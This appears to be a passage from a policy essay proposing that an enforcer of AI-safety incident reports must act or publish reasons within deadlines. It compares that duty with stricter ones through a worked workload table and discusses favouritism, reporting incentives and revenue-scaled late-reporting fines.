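2. Within 90 days of opening the file, the enforcer brings a case, starts a full investigation, or closes the file and publishes its reasons.
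3. A full investigation ends within 12 months in a case, a settlement or published reasons for closing the file.
4. The reasons cover the seriousness of the incident, the strength of the evidence and the treatment of similar reports. The enforcer may withhold details that would help an attacker.
5. If the enforcer misses a deadline, any person harmed, any employee who reported the incident and any registered safety group may ask a state court to order a decision. The court may also reject reasons that ignore the evidence or have nothing to do with the breach, but it may not order a penalty.

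Suppose an enforcer receives 40 reports a year, six of them serious, and has enough staff for 12 full investigations. Proving a breach takes a full investigation, and closing a file with reasons takes a tenth as much work. The table compares this rule with two stricter duties, assuming that under the stricter duties the enforcer takes reports in the order they arrive.

| Duty | Files finished in a year | Files left over | Serious incidents investigated |
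|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise every incident | 12 | 28 | About 2 of 6 |
| Investigate every incident | 12 | 28 | About 2 of 6 |
| Act or give reasons | 8 investigations and 32 closures | 0 | 6 of 6 |

Under the duty to give reasons, the workload is equivalent to 11.2 investigations (8 + 32 × 0.1), which leaves a little time for defending decisions in court. Under either stricter duty, the backlog would reach 84 files after three years. A sensible enforcer would deal with the serious incidents first and neglect the minor ones, but it would then be choosing cases without having to explain its choices, a practice the law was meant to end.

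An incident is not always a breach, so a duty to penalise would also mean fining developers that took every reasonable precaution and reported an accident promptly. Other developers would learn to report less. A duty to investigate is fairer, but an overworked office could satisfy it with 40 superficial inquiries.

Suppose one of the six serious reports concerns a company whose founder is a friend of the attorney general. Under a duty to investigate, the attorney general can leave that report among the 28 unfinished files and blame a lack of staff. If the office has a duty to give reasons, it must publish an explanation that journalists, competitors and a judge can compare with 31 others. Those files may supply the comparator that is usually hard to find.

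The result depends on keeping explanations short. If explaining each closure took a fifth as much work as an investigation, the enforcer could manage only five investigations and would miss a serious incident. Officials under pressure might also write the same vague paragraph every time, and a judge who respects their expertise might accept it. Naming companies in the published reasons could discourage reporting, but without names outsiders could not check for favouritism.

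A developer could still avoid the procedure by hiding the incident, as long as no employee or victim reported it. For late reports, an automatic fine would work better than a duty to give reasons, since an official can identify the breach by checking the date, and late reporting is the one problem that California's water penalty seems to have reduced. But the fine would have to rise with the developer's revenue, because a $3,000 fine equals about three minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.
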